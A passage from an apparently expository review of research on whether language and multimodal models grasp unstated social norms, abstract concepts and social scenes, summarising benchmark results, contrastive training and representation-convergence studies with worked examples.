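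The researchers wrote 120 scenes, showed them to 210 people, and kept 51 in which the intended object got the most votes or tied for the most. They then used a program to vary the details, producing 9,000 scenes. Given only the description, the twelve models chose the intended object 44% of the time on average, and GPT-4.1, the best of them, did so 57% of the time. Rewriting the scene in formal logic made almost no difference on average. Adding a list of the norms to the logical version raised GPT-4.1 to 99.6% and the average to 71%.

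Abrams and colleagues conclude that models have weak knowledge of unstated norms but can follow them once they are stated. They suggest that people rarely write down such norms, like not using a stranger's toothbrush. This result seriously challenges the view that text is enough, because the norms concern cleaning and cooking, which people learn by doing.

The human answers make this result harder to interpret. People could select several objects, and depending on the norm, just 31% to 65% of their answers picked only the intended object. The two kinds of conflict had some of the lowest figures, at 37% and 31%. Many of the other answers included the intended object, so people were not simply guessing. But a request can be ambiguous even to someone who knows all the norms. A list of norms also reveals which considerations the examiners had in mind, so part of the jump to 99.6% may reflect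 clearer instructions rather than new knowledge. Most of the models were small ones from 2024 and 2025, and larger current models might do much better.

Like the 555 scenarios, these scenes are written descriptions. They state which mugs are dirty, whereas a robot would have to see that.

### What comes to mind for "sympathy"

The tests described so far specified what models should judge. *The Grounding Gap* (Chlapanis, Menis Mastromichalakis and Papadimitriou, 2026) examined what models produce when the kind of content is left open. It repeated, with models, a German experiment in which people listed whatever came to mind for abstract nouns. A sample answer for "sympathy" is "hug, friends, joy, sun". A hug is something people perceive or do with their bodies, friends are social, joy is an inner state, and the sun is only an association.

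The researchers gave 293 such nouns, translated into English, to 21 models and asked each model ten times for four properties of each noun. A language model then sorted the answers into the four categories, and re-sorting some by hand barely changed the results.

Chlapanis and colleagues compared models with people by working out what share of each one's answers to a noun fell into a given category, such as inner states. A model correlates well with people in that category if, like them, it mentions feelings often for "longing" and rarely for "theory". The researchers calculated this correlation across all the nouns for each of four categories and averaged the results.

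No model's agreement with people rose above about 0.37, whereas the researchers estimate that two panels of people would agree at about 0.97. Three leading models, from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, gave far more purely verbal associations than people did and far fewer inner states and emotions. Larger models were no closer to people than smaller ones, and models resembled each other more than they resembled people.

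The researchers then asked models directly to rate 751 nouns on 14 dimensions, including colour, taste, movement, emotion and morality. People had done the same ratings in another experiment, by saying how far they agreed with statements such as "I relate this word with human emotion". The best model's ratings had a correlation of 0.76 with people's.

| Task | Best model | Two panels of people |
|---|---|---|
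| Four properties that come to mind, 293 abstract nouns | 0.37 | 0.97 |
| Five clues to help someone guess the word, 236 abstract words | 0.36 | 0.91 |
| Ratings on 14 named dimensions, 751 nouns | 0.76 | 0.89 or 0.78 |

Chlapanis and colleagues put the last ceiling at 0.89 in the main text but at 0.78 in an appendix that averages the 14 dimensions, where they describe the strongest models as essentially at the human level. So on direct questions the models were either somewhat below people or about level with them, depending on which figure is used. Gemini 3.1 Pro still scored only 0.12 on self-motion, compared with 0.88 on the sensory dimensions. Xu and colleagues had also found that models did worse on sensory and motor features than on others.

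The researchers also examined two small models from Google's Gemma family using sparse autoencoders, which break a network's activity into separate features that people can try to interpret. Some features tracked the human ratings for emotion, social content and the senses. When the researchers strengthened a social feature, the share of social properties in the model's answers rose by 14.7 percentage points. The models therefore had usable information of this kind but did not draw on it as people do in free answers.

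### A fairer yardstick

A ceiling of 0.97 is a hard standard, because it describes how well one whole panel of people predicts another. The norms study did the reverse and compared models with single people. One can work out roughly how a single person would do here as well. If two panels of N people correlate at R, a standard formula (Spearman–Brown, which Chlapanis and colleagues also use) gives the correlation between two individuals as

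r = R / (N − (N − 1)R)

and the correlation between one individual and a panel's average is the square root of r × R. In the clue-giving task, R was 0.91 and about 30 people answered for each word. That makes r about 0.25, and one person's correlation with the panel about 0.48. The best model's 0.36 is below that, but the gap is much smaller than the one between 0.36 and 0.91.

For the direct ratings, which had about 24 people per word, the same calculation gives one person a score of 0.32 or 0.47, depending on which ceiling is right. The best model's 0.76 is far above both. These figures are rough, and averaging over ten runs gives the models some advantage. Even so, the contrast remains when models are compared with an ordinary person. They were worse at producing humanlike associations but better at judging them on request.

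The clue-giving task is weaker evidence about spontaneity than it looks, because people and models were instructed *not* to list whatever came to mind. The first task called for spontaneous answers, but it compared English answers from models with German answers from people. The experiments have different flaws, but both showed a large gap. Developers also train chatbots to be informative, which might favour dictionary-like answers over "hug" or "joy".

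*The Grounding Gap* can't show what models learn from text alone. Its 21 models include text-only ones, such as Llama 3.1 and Qwen3, but also Claude, Gemini and GPT-5.4, which take images. The two models closest to people in the first experiment, Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3 8B, were both text-only, so the ability to take images did not close the gap. But the models also differ in many other ways, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of images.

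### Knowledge that stays unused

A system seems to lack an intuitive grasp, in the sense of noticing what matters without being told, if it can rate a word's emotional content when asked but seldom brings up emotion by itself. This description fits language models quite well, with two reservations.

Associating concepts differently is not necessarily a defect. The blind people who could name the colours of fruit, for example, did not sort fruit by colour. Listing properties of "justice" is also not a social situation, so a model might give bookish answers to that task and still recognise that someone is upset.

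*LoSoNA* (Winiarek, Bilski and Jacniacki, 2026) comes closer to real social life by testing models on group chats. Each of eight models read a conversation in which the other members followed an unstated rule, then wrote the next message. Friends in one group might, for example, answer bad news with practical suggestions rather than sympathy, so a newcomer who offered condolences would seem awkward. Without a hint, the models followed the group's rule in an average of 33% of the 38 scenarios. The average rose to 46% when the instructions mentioned that a repeated pattern or norm might be relevant, without saying what it was.

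The models varied widely around that average. Claude Fable 5 went from 47% to 82%, and Gemini 3.1 Pro from 37% to 84%. GPT-5.5 hardly changed, and Mistral Medium 3.1 got worse. The starting scores were low partly because Winiarek and colleagues kept only scenarios in which an assistant's usual polite reply tended to break the rule. The conversations were artificial, and a Gemini model did the marking. But the hint gave the two models that improved most no information about the group, so everything they needed was already in the conversation and they had not used it before.

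The more someone has to tell a system, the more it lacks. An experienced colleague might advise a new care worker to watch how each resident likes things done. People often give each other general advice like this, and the newcomer still has to do the noticing. If a model needs only a reminder of this kind, its developers could put one in its standing instructions, or train it until it no longer needs one. But if someone has to tell the model that a particular resident wants to be left alone when she is sad, that person has done the noticing for it.

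GPT-5.5's result is harder to interpret because the model may have been unable to work out the rules, or it may have worked them out but kept to its usual manner. Häggström makes this distinction between knowing a norm and being inclined to follow it. Also asking each model to state the group's rule would distinguish between these explanations.

Extra sensors would not help with either problem. Even if a camera showed a model the photograph on the blanket, and the model could describe it well when asked, it might not mention the photograph unprompted.

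## What training on images and sound adds to a language model

A camera helps a language model only if something converts its pictures into a form the model can process. Training on pictures gives the model a new kind of input, and it might also change the knowledge the model can use when given only text.

### How pictures and sounds get in

A language model represents each word or piece of a word as a vector, so pictures have to become vectors of the same kind. *A failure of Imagination* (Singh, He and Linzen, 2026) describes a popular design in which developers attach an image encoder, a separate neural network already trained to process pictures, to a finished text-only model.

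1. The encoder divides a picture into small patches, for instance 14 rows of 14, and turns each patch into a vector.
2. A trained layer converts these 196 vectors into the format of the language model's word vectors.
3. The language model takes in the converted vectors together with the words of a question, such as "What is the woman doing?", and predicts the answer piece by piece.
4. When the prediction is wrong, training adjusts the connecting layer and usually the language model's own weights as well.

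Sound can enter in much the same way. Software cuts a recording into short segments and measures how strong each pitch is in each one. An encoder turns the measurements into vectors, and another trained layer converts those into a form the language model can use. A simpler system transcribes the speech first, but if someone says "I'm fine" in a flat voice, the transcript leaves out the tone.

Some newer models don't need a ready-made image encoder. The models in *More Than Seeing* (2026) take in image patches through a single layer and learn from pictures and text together.

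### Three photos and three captions

Some image encoders, such as DINOv2, learn from pictures alone. Others, such as OpenAI's CLIP, learn from captioned pictures by contrastive learning, which rewards similar vectors for a picture and its own caption and dissimilar vectors for mismatched ones. Let sᵢⱼ be the similarity between picture i and caption j, on a scale from −1 to 1. For N pairs, training minimises

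L = −(1/2N) Σᵢ [ log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sᵢⱼ/τ) ) + log( exp(sᵢᵢ/τ) / Σⱼ exp(sⱼᵢ/τ) ) ]

The first term measures how well picture i picks out its own caption from all the captions, and the second how well caption i picks out its own picture. The temperature τ determines how much small differences in similarity count. Suppose that two half-trained encoders give these similarities:

| | "Woman by a window" | "Breakfast tray" | "Woman in an armchair" |
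|---|---|---|---|
| Photo of the woman by the window | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.5 |
| Photo of the tray | 0.0 | 0.9 | 0.2 |
| Photo of the woman in the armchair | 0.6 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

With τ = 0.5, the first row becomes exp(1.6) = 4.95, exp(0.2) = 1.22 and exp(1.0) = 2.72. The right caption gets 4.95 / 8.89 = 0.557 of the total, so the loss for the first photo is −log 0.557 = 0.585. The losses for the other two photos are 0.345 and 0.751. Matching captions to photos gives 0.627, 0.339 and 0.712. The overall loss is the average of the six numbers, 0.56. Encoders that could not tell matching pairs from mismatched ones would get log 3, or 1.10.

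The armchair pair contributes most to the loss because the encoders partly confuse the two women. Training therefore pushes the encoders to tell them apart, and the only differences in the captions are the window and the armchair. If one of the women is slumped and no caption says so, the loss doesn't specifically reward the encoders for keeping that detail. Larger batches force finer distinctions, but only ones found in the captions, so reporting bias affects which details the encoders learn to detect.

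### Seeing more or knowing more

Singh and colleagues call a model weakly multimodal if training on pictures lets it answer questions about them but doesn't change how it handles plain text. In a strongly multimodal model, that training also improves how it handles text alone. In the care home, a strongly multimodal model might infer more from a written note that the resident "sat facing the window", while a weakly multimodal one would need a camera in the room to benefit from its training on pictures.

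### 4,442 words

The most detailed case that training on images changes a model's grasp of words comes from Xu, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Large language models without grounding recover non-sensorimotor but not sensorimotor features*. They compared models with people on about 4,442 English words, using two sets of human ratings. The Glasgow norms, from 829 people, supplied seven scales not tied to a particular sense, such as how pleasant, exciting or easy to imagine a word is. The Lancaster norms, from 3,500 people, supplied scores for six senses and five parts of the body.

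GPT-3.5 and Google's PaLM had learned from text, while GPT-4 and Google's Gemini had also learned from images. Each model rated the words four times, following almost the same instructions as the people. The researchers had to ask how far "human beings" experience a word, because the OpenAI models kept replying that they had no body. The table gives some of the rank correlations between the models' ratings and people's average ratings. Some of these figures come from an earlier version of the study, *Does Conceptual Representation Require Embodiment?* (2023).

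| Scale | GPT-3.5 | GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Pleasantness | 0.90 | 0.93 |
| Excitement | 0.64 | 0.64 |
| Feeling in control | 0.62 | 0.63 |
| Concreteness | 0.71 | 0.93 |
| Ease of imagining | 0.26 | 0.91 |
| Sight | 0.27 | 0.76 |
| Movement of the feet and legs | 0.38 | 0.58 |

Xu and colleagues also tested whether a single run of a model agreed with a person as closely as two people agree with each other. They found no sign that GPT-4 fell short of this standard on any of the seven Glasgow scales, on four of the six senses, or on two of the five body parts. The other three models fell short on every sense and every body part. Among the senses, GPT-4 fell furthest short on hearing. That may reflect a lack of training on sound, but people also agree with each other more about hearing than about taste or smell, so the standard is higher.

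To find out whether training on images explained GPT-4's lead, the researchers measured how strongly each scale correlated with sight in people's ratings. The correlation was 0.69 for ease of imagining and 0.01 for taste. The newer models improved more on scales that correlated more strongly with sight. The strength of this correlation accounted for 70% of the variation in GPT-4's gains over GPT-3.5 and 26% of the variation in Gemini's over PaLM. In the earlier version, the pattern weakened when the researchers replaced sight with a less visual scale.

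### What else had changed

The pattern is what one would expect if images helped, but Xu and colleagues acknowledge that they could not isolate the effect of images. GPT-4 was also a newer model than GPT-3.5, and OpenAI had published little about how the two differed. PaLM is a poor baseline too, since it returned sensory ratings for only 2,474 of the words. Several results suggest that something other than images contributed to the pattern.

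GPT-3.5 fell further short of human agreement on taste than on any other sense, by 2.79 standard deviations, while GPT-4 fell short by only 0.05. Pictures probably didn't cause this improvement, because taste ratings are unrelated to sight ratings. This measure also depends on how much individual people vary, so it may not rank the gains in the same order as the correlations do. Gemini, which was trained on images and video, was still far behind people on every sense, including sight.

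Xu and colleagues also report that DeepSeek-V3, a later model, performed about as well as GPT-4, which they take as confirmation that language models struggle with the senses. But DeepSeek-V3 is a text-only model, so its result also counts against the idea that GPT-4 needed training on images to do as well as it did.

Text must also contain more information about sight than GPT-3.5's score of 0.27 reflects. Simple word vectors that Chen and colleagues built from Chinese text predicted sight ratings at 0.78, although with an equation fitted to human ratings of other words. GPT-3.5 may have had much of the information but been bad at turning it into ratings. Its 0.26 for ease of imagining also looks odd beside its 0.71 for concreteness, a closely related scale.

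### The same model before and after

A cleaner comparison gives the same written questions to a text-only model and to the multimodal model built from it. In *Does Visual Grounding Enhance the Understanding of Embodied Knowledge*, Yang, Wang and colleagues (2025) wrote 1,400 multiple-choice questions about sensory experience, such as whether frying or steaming fish is louder, and whether the elbows are higher than the hips when someone stands with hands behind the back.

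| Text-only model | Score | With image training |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna 7B | 38.3% | 41.6% |
| Mistral 7B | 43.0% | 45.6% |
| Qwen2 7B | 49.4% | 51.0% |
| Qwen2 72B | 62.3% | 63.9% |

The average gain was 2.3 percentage points, and people scored 86%. Training GPT-4o mini on text questions of this kind raised its score from 58% to 79%, though the same approach did not help the Qwen2 models. All these models date from 2024 or earlier, but image training in that period did little to improve models' knowledge of the senses.

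Training on images can help a language model use what it already knows. In *Vision-and-Language Training Helps Deploy Taxonomic Knowledge but Does Not Fundamentally Alter It*, Qin, Varghese and colleagues (2025) compared seven pairs of models, with one model in each pair trained on images as well as text. They turned scenes into written descriptions and asked questions that depended on categories. A description might mention a dog, and the question an animal. The image-trained model did better in six pairs. But when asked directly whether a cat is an animal, the two models in most pairs scored about the same, and the two models in each pair organised their concepts almost identically. Language models often fail to use the social knowledge they have, so help with using it could be worth more than new facts. However, this experiment tested knowledge of things like dogs and furniture, and the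 effect may not extend to moods.

Buzeta, del Rio and colleagues (2026) found in *Seeing to Generalize* that training on images can improve a model's ability to retrieve information from text alone. Their models read long lists of statements such as "John lives in Mumbai" and "Orange is liked by John", then had to say where the person who likes oranges lives. Qwen3-VL-8B, which had been trained on images, scored 76.0%, compared with 62.6% for the model it was built from.

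To find out why, the researchers trained a small network on lists of up to eight coloured shapes. It learned to rely on an item's place in the list, and its accuracy fell to 37.2% on longer lists. Position is unreliable in pictures, so training on them forced the network to link things by what they were. It continued to do this when it went back to text, and scored 69.5% on the longer lists. A text-only network trained with meaningless filler between the items reached 57.5%, so part of the gain came from handling longer inputs.

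Singh and colleagues tested whether training on images helps language models with a visual task, where one would most expect a benefit. They gave models a list of line coordinates and asked how many rectangles and how many trapeziums the lines would form, which is much easier to answer with the drawing in view. Given only the coordinates, the image-trained versions of Qwen 2.5 and Mistral Nemo did no better than the text-only versions, and their internal states contained no more information about the shapes.

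The researchers then trained a copy of Qwen to take a drawing's coordinates and produce the same internal vectors that the original produced from the drawing itself. The copy got better at counting from coordinates alone, even for drawings more complicated than any it had trained on. So a model can learn something from pictures that it can use with text, but the usual training, which rewards right answers about pictures, does not require it to.

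### Learning from pictures from the start

Models that learn from pictures and text together might mix the two more thoroughly. *Scaling Native Multimodal Pre-Training From Scratch* (2026) kept the amount of text fixed at 250 billion word pieces and varied the amount of multimodal training material. Average scores on 16 text tests stayed about the same, but models also trained on pictures were better at spatial reasoning in words. This advantage grew with model size, up to the largest model, which had 3 billion weights. The result fits Singh and colleagues' definition of strong multimodality for one kind of knowledge.

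The benefit doesn't seem to extend much further. *More Than Seeing* compared similar models trained with and without the visual content and found that learning from plain text hardly changed. In *Beyond Language Modeling* (2026), adding uncaptioned video to the training data slightly improved next-word prediction on one collection of text. Image training can also make a model worse at text tasks. *Bridging the Missing-Modality Gap* (2026) reports that the multimodal model LLaVA, which was built on the text-only model Vicuna, did worse than Vicuna on written general-knowledge and science questions.

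Perception depends on training with recordings. *Text-Centric Post-Training for Omni-Modal Reasoning* (2026) studied a model that takes in sound and video. Training it to reason on text alone lowered its perception scores and could not fully replace audio-visual training.

### Do text and pictures lead to the same place?

Pictures might add little because the models had already learned from text most of what pictures contain. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024), in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, argue that neural networks trained on different kinds of data are converging on a shared statistical model of reality. The name refers to Plato's cave, whose prisoners see only shadows of real things. On this view, pictures and sentences are both like shadows, and a good enough learner would infer the same underlying reality from either.

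Part of their argument is mathematical. Certain contrastive learners come to give two things a and b a similarity of

K(a, b) = log [ P(a, b) / (P(a) P(b)) ]

plus a constant. P(a, b) is how often the two occur close together, and P(a) and P(b) are how often each occurs at all. If wheelchairs and ramps occur together four times as often as chance would predict, K is log 4, whether the learner counts photographs or sentences. Huh and colleagues checked this with colours, and got roughly the same arrangement from images as from text.

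The proof assumes that every event leaves exactly one distinct trace in each medium. Huh and colleagues accept that this is a simplification. A picture cannot easily express "I believe in the freedom of speech", and words may not convey a total eclipse. Reporting bias is another problem, because it makes events appear in text more or less often than they happen in life.

Their main test used 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. For each one, a vision model listed the ten most similar pictures, a language model listed the ten most similar captions, and the score was the share of the ten items that appeared on both lists. Better language models matched vision models more closely, but the score only reached 0.16, or fewer than two shared items in ten, compared with about 0.01 by chance.

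*Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) objects that with so few pictures, two models may pick the same neighbour because there is nothing closer. With millions to choose from, a vision model might match a car with another in the same pose, while a language model might match the car's caption with another about the same make. When the researchers enlarged the collection to 15 million, the overlap between the neighbours picked by vision and language models fell from 0.135 to 0.008. The overlap between two vision models or two language models stayed at 0.35 or higher. Language and vision models still agreed about broad neighbourhoods, defined as the nearest 1% of the collection. Longer captions helped only up to 100–250 words, so missing detail in the captions explains only part of the disagreement. Smaller tests with video and sound showed the same pattern.

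Koepke and colleagues also found that recent language models no longer followed the upward trend. Herbst, Roschmann and colleagues (2026), in *Where Does Alignment Emerge and What Does It Mean?*, replied that this depends on the captions. With careful descriptions written by people, language models that did better on a general-knowledge test matched vision models more closely (a correlation of 0.66). This was still true when the researchers cut the descriptions to a tenth of their length. The overlap rose above 0.3, compared with about 0.5 for two models of the same kind. But they again used 1,024 pictures at a time, so their reply supports the trend for broad agreement and does not answer the objection about fine detail.

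Broad agreement between two models' representations can still be enough to transfer a concept from one to the other. *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis in Jacobian-Space* (2026) took the vector that makes a text-only model more likely to produce a certain word, rotated it suitably, and added it to a multimodal model's representation of one region of a picture. The multimodal model then reported a different object in that region.

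This suggests that text can teach a model a good deal about what kinds of things there are and which belong together, and that pictures should add most in the fine detail. Pictures should therefore help more with judging whether an old woman's back is more bent than it was yesterday than with recognizing that she is sitting on a bed. However, these experiments compared cars and Wikipedia pictures, and the findings may not apply to posture.

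### Words for things nobody can photograph

Images have helped least with abstract words. Yang and colleagues describe a 2021 experiment in which early multimodal models beat a text-only model at judging how similar words are when the words were concrete. In Xu and colleagues' study, scores on the three scales closest to mood (pleasantness, excitement and feeling in control) hardly changed between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. GPT-3.5 already scored 0.90 on pleasantness, which left little room for improvement, but there was plenty of room on the other two.

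The earlier version of that study also split the words into a more abstract half and a more concrete half. GPT-4's typical correlation with people was 0.56 on the abstract half, up from GPT-3.5's 0.35, and 0.65 on the concrete half, up from 0.43. These similar gains suggest that GPT-4 improved because it was a better model overall, since learning from pictures should have helped clearly more with concrete words. Chlapanis and colleagues likewise found that models able to take in images were no closer to people in their associations with abstract nouns.

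Qin and colleagues have preliminary evidence that image training helps most with categories whose members look alike. Dogs and other mammals look somewhat alike, but a grieving person may be stooped, talkative or busy washing the dishes. None of the before-and-after comparisons tested words for grief, privacy or embarrassment. Captions seldom say that a woman in a photograph is grieving, so a model has few chances to connect the word with a bent back.

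## How well models that see and hear read social situations

Training on pictures does little to help a model understand a word like "grief", but it might still help the model recognise a grieving woman on camera. Several research groups have asked models questions about pictures and videos of people and compared their answers with human ones. The models' results range from better than a typical person to less than half the human score. Much of the variation comes from differences in the questions and in how researchers built the tests.

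### Three seconds of two people

*Modeling Dynamic Social Vision Highlights Gaps Between Deep Learning and Humans* (Garcia, McMahon and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 image, video and language models with people, using 250 three-second clips of everyday activities. At least ten people had rated each clip on scales such as how far apart the people were, whether they faced each other, whether they were communicating or acting together, and how pleasant or intense the scene was. Four other people had watched the clips in a brain scanner.

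The researchers fed each clip to a model, recorded its internal activity, and fitted an equation that predicted a rating from this activity, without asking the model any questions. They fitted the equations on 200 clips and tested them on the other 50. The language models couldn't process video, so 150 volunteers wrote one-sentence descriptions of the clips, at least five for each, and the language models received those instead.

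Image models best predicted the layout of the scene, including how far apart people were and whether they faced each other. For every rating of actions, communication or mood, the best predictor was a language model given only the descriptions.

The results don't show that language models are better at social perception, because they were given volunteers' descriptions, while the vision models had to interpret the clips directly. Someone who writes "two friends talking on a sofa" has already worked out that they are friends and that they are talking. The instructions also asked for the "actions and interactions" in the clip, which Garcia and colleagues think may have favoured the language models. Shuffling the words made no significant difference to most of the ratings, so the equations could largely rely on whether words like "talking" were present.

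The brain scans also suggest that people don't make these judgements by describing the scene to themselves. No language model was the best predictor of activity in any brain area examined. Video models did better than image models in several areas that respond to movement, bodies and social interaction, but they predicted activity there much less well than in the areas that recognise faces and places.

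The study provides little evidence about current systems. Of the models tested, 348 handled single images and only eight handled video. The language models included GPT-2 (2019) and BERT (2018).

### Twelve numbers

Two follow-up studies used the same clips to find out what the vision models lacked. In *Simple 3D Pose Features Support Human and Machine Social Scene Understanding*, Qin and Isik (2025) used software to estimate the 3D positions of 45 points on each person's body. An equation based only on these positions outperformed 99% of the vision models at predicting how much two people faced each other, 98% at predicting whether they were acting together, and 76% at predicting whether they were communicating. Only the result for facing was statistically significant.

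The researchers then reduced each person to six numbers, three for where the person was and three for which way they faced. These twelve numbers predicted the ratings almost as well as all 270 coordinates. Without depth, the correlation with people's ratings fell by an average of 0.29. Adding the twelve numbers to the vision models helped 92% of those models predict communication better.

The network that supplied the body positions predicted the ratings poorly when the researchers used its internal activity instead of its finished output. So a network can contain information in a form that a simple equation can't use.

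A depth camera might therefore be enough to tell whether two people in a care home lounge are talking to each other. It would show the resident who says she is fine only as a seated woman facing a window. Qin and Isik expect that judging motives and intentions takes more than position and direction.

### Which clip is the odd one out?

The other follow-up, *Behavioral Geometric Supervision Aligns Video Foundation Models with Human Social Perception* (Garcia and Isik, 2026), changed the training and kept the video as it was. In the study, 245 people watched three clips at a time and picked the odd one out, making 49,484 choices in all. The researchers used these choices to adjust fewer than 2% of the weights in several models.

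Suppose clip i shows friends hugging, clip j a nurse comforting a patient, and clip k an argument, and someone picks the argument as the odd one out. Training then applies the penalty

L = max(0, d(i, j) − d(i, k) + 0.2)

where d is the distance between the model's vectors for two clips. If the hug is 0.5 from the comforting scene and 0.4 from the argument, perhaps because the hug and the argument both take place in a kitchen, the penalty is 0.3. It disappears once the comforting scene is closer to the hug than the argument is, by at least 0.2. Another term pushes the overall pattern of distances towards the human one.

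| | Variation in people's similarity judgements explained |
|---|---|
| V-JEPA 2.1, a video model, before this training | 5.8% |
| Best language model, given descriptions | 13.4% |
| V-JEPA 2.1 after this training | 16.5% |
| Human ceiling | 21.3% |

These figures are for clips held out of training. A copy of the video model trained to imitate the language model's similarities reached only 12.3%, so training on human choices taught the video model something that the descriptions did not. Using the model trained on human choices also raised a simple classifier's accuracy from 55% to 81% when sorting interactions between moving geometric shapes. People agree with each other about 83% of the time on these interactions.

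The model improved without better cameras because the clips already contained the information it needed. Its earlier training had given it little reason to organise that information the way people do. This supports the middle position, that software needs more senses but no body. It also shows that a model gets much more from recordings when it learns which similarities matter to people. But here those people were mostly students at an American university, with an average age of 19.5, and they might not group scenes in a care home the way its staff would.

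### A chatbot rates film scenes

In *GPT-4V shows human-like social perceptual capabilities at phenomenological and neural levels*, Santavirta, Wu and colleagues (2025) tested a multimodal chatbot on 468 stills and 234 short clips, mostly from Hollywood films. Despite the title, the main results come from GPT-4.1, an OpenAI model from April 2025. The model rated how strongly each of 136 social features, such as crying, feeling lonely and ignoring someone, was present. For each clip, it received eight frames and a transcript of the speech.

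Ten people had rated every feature in every scene. The table shows average correlations with other people's average ratings.

| | Stills | Clips |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1, average of five runs | 0.74 | 0.74 |
| One person | 0.59 | 0.66 |
| Average of five people | 0.75 | 0.81 |

GPT-4.1's ratings were closer to the average human rating than a single person's were for 95% of the features in stills and 85% in clips. As with everyday norms, comparing individuals with an average favours the model. The researchers also compared the model with the average of all ten raters, but compared each group of five with the average of only five others, which is noisier. The gap between the model and a group of five is therefore probably somewhat larger than the table shows.

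The researchers also used the ratings to map which parts of the brain responded to each feature in 97 people watching film clips. The maps based on GPT-4.1's ratings closely resembled those based on human ratings.

GPT-4.1's ratings of the clips had a correlation with people's ratings of 0.93 for crying but only 0.27 for ignoring someone, which consists mostly of things that don't happen, such as a glance or a reply. The model also did clearly worse than individual people on yelling and whispering, no doubt because a transcript doesn't record volume. And it tended to give lower ratings than people did when a feature was only faintly present. These last two weaknesses are relevant to the care home, where the voice mattered and the signs were faint.

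Film scenes are also unusually easy to interpret. The actors want the audience to understand them, the director has chosen what to show, and the model may have read about the film. Santavirta and colleagues gave GPT-4.1 a list of what to look for, so a high rating for "feeling lonely" doesn't mean the model would have mentioned loneliness unprompted.

### Whether a face shows a feeling

These studies measure agreement with onlookers, who can also be wrong about what someone feels. In *Emotional Expressions Reconsidered* (2019), the psychologist Lisa Feldman Barrett and colleagues reviewed the evidence that faces reveal anger, disgust, fear, happiness, sadness and surprise. They concluded that people smile when happy and scowl when angry more often than chance would predict, but that expressions vary a great deal across cultures, situations, and people in the same situation. The same facial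 movement can accompany different emotions or none, as when someone scowls in concentration.

A facial expression can be linked to a feeling and still be a poor basis for judging it. Suppose a man is angry in 100 out of 1,000 moments and scowls in 30 of those. He also scowls in 90 of the other 900, because he is reading small print or the sun is in his eyes. He is three times as likely to scowl when angry, yet he is angry during only 30 of his 120 scowls, or a quarter. A camera that detected scowls perfectly and reported each one as anger would be wrong three times out of four.

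Alan Cowen and colleagues reported more regularity in *Sixteen facial expressions occur in similar contexts worldwide* (2021), which used neural networks to analyse six million videos from 144 countries. Particular expressions tended to occur in similar contexts, such as weddings or sports, across the world's regions. But a video's context doesn't show what the people in it felt, and the network had learned to classify expressions from human labels. The two findings are also compatible, since a weak link can show up clearly across millions of videos and still be unreliable for a single face on a single occasion.

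Barrett and colleagues' review counts most heavily against devices that are said to read emotions from faces alone. It counts much less against a system that combines the face with posture, voice, the situation and information about the person, as the care worker did. But it does limit what any of these scores can mean. When a model and human raters both label an actress's face as sad, the model has matched the raters' interpretation, but she may not feel sad. Tests can partly avoid this problem by asking what people are doing, or what would be fitting to do next.

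### What to do next

Egocentric video is filmed with a camera worn on the head or chest, so it shows a situation from the point of view of someone in it. *EGONORMIA* (Rezaei, Fu and colleagues, 2025) contains 1,853 questions about 1,077 such videos. For each question, a model picks the most fitting of five next actions and the best reason for it. In one video, a hiking partner is stuck in mud. Helping is cooperative and keeping away is safe, but the correct answer is to get to dry ground first. Like the mugs in SNIC, many of the questions involve conflicting norms, but here the model has to work out the situation from the video.

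| Model | Action and reason both right |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Flash (Google) | 53.7% |
| o4-mini (OpenAI) | 50.0% |
| GPT-4.1 (OpenAI) | 49.8% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (Anthropic) | 36.0% |
| People | 92.4% |

The researchers then read the models' reasoning on 100 of the tasks. Over 70% of the errors came from judging the norms badly, for instance by putting politeness before safety, and under 25% came from misperceiving the scene, so better perception would have fixed only a minority of them. This is surprising because models beat nearly everyone at estimating what is appropriate in the 555 written scenarios. But each scenario covered only one behaviour, and knowing how acceptable each of five actions is in general isn't enough to choose the best one for a particular path and amount of mud.

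Rezaei and colleagues also replaced the video with a written description, and GPT-4o's score fell from 39.8% to 21.0%. They attribute the drop to a basic limit of language. A simpler explanation is that an older model, Gemini 1.5 Flash, wrote the descriptions and may have left out important details. But when the task was to identify every sensible action, GPT-4o did better with the description (66.0%) than with the video (59.6%).

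### Heavy objects that aren't there

Mime has no speech or props, so viewers have to rely on movement. Li, Tjandrasuwita and colleagues wrote 806 questions about 101 mime videos for *MIMEQA*. People answered 86.0% correctly. The best model, Gemini 2.5 Pro, answered 38.3% correctly, and GPT-4o answered 31.3%.

Models had the most trouble identifying what a mime was pretending to hold or do. Gemini 2.5 Pro got this right 28.4% of the time, while people got it right 89.8% of the time. On questions about what characters believed or wanted, it scored 54.7% and people scored 93.3%. It could answer some of those questions from their wording alone, since it scored 32.0% on them without any video. Its overall score was 13 percentage points higher on videos that contained written text, such as a sign.

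Models sometimes relied on what usually happens instead of what the video showed. In one performance, surgeons use their phones during an operation and leave one inside the patient, who dies. When asked about the surgeons' professionalism, Gemini 1.5 Pro praised them for performing surgery and mourning the patient.

If understanding depends on having a body, models should fail at mime, because recognising an invisible weight seems to draw on having lifted things. The result fits that view, but it also fits a shortage of mime in the training data. Mime is also an odd test of how well models read people in daily life, because a mime exaggerates so that strangers will understand, while the resident at the window may be trying to hide how she feels.

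An extra channel of information can make a model worse at reading social situations. Li and colleagues tried to help models by adding labels from software that recognises actions from body position. The labels helped Qwen2.5-VL, an open model from China, identify a few more imaginary objects, but its score on questions about what characters were thinking fell from 52% to 35%. The software could recognise only 60 actions and sometimes labelled a quarrel as nausea or vomiting.

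### Looking at the same thing

Very young children also communicate mainly without words, and they aren't performing. *Before Words, Beyond Speech* (Huynh, Bravo-Sánchez and colleagues, 2026) introduced NEST, a test with 14,024 questions about 1,208 clips of about 12 seconds each. Most of the clips show young children with the adults looking after them. On the public part of the test, people got 87.5% and the best model, Qwen3.5-27B, got 76.0%, though the model's accuracy varied widely within it.

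| Question | People | Qwen3.5-27B |
|---|---|---|
| Where does the scene take place? | 90.6% | 94.9% |
| What is the main activity? | 67.8% | 83.4% |
| What is this person attending to? | 88.7% | 91.7% |
| Are these people sharing attention? | 93.2% | 62.0% |
| What happens at a given moment? | 95.3% | 67.3% |
| What caused this reaction? | 86.1% | 76.7% |
| What did this action lead to? | 94.0% | 58.3% |

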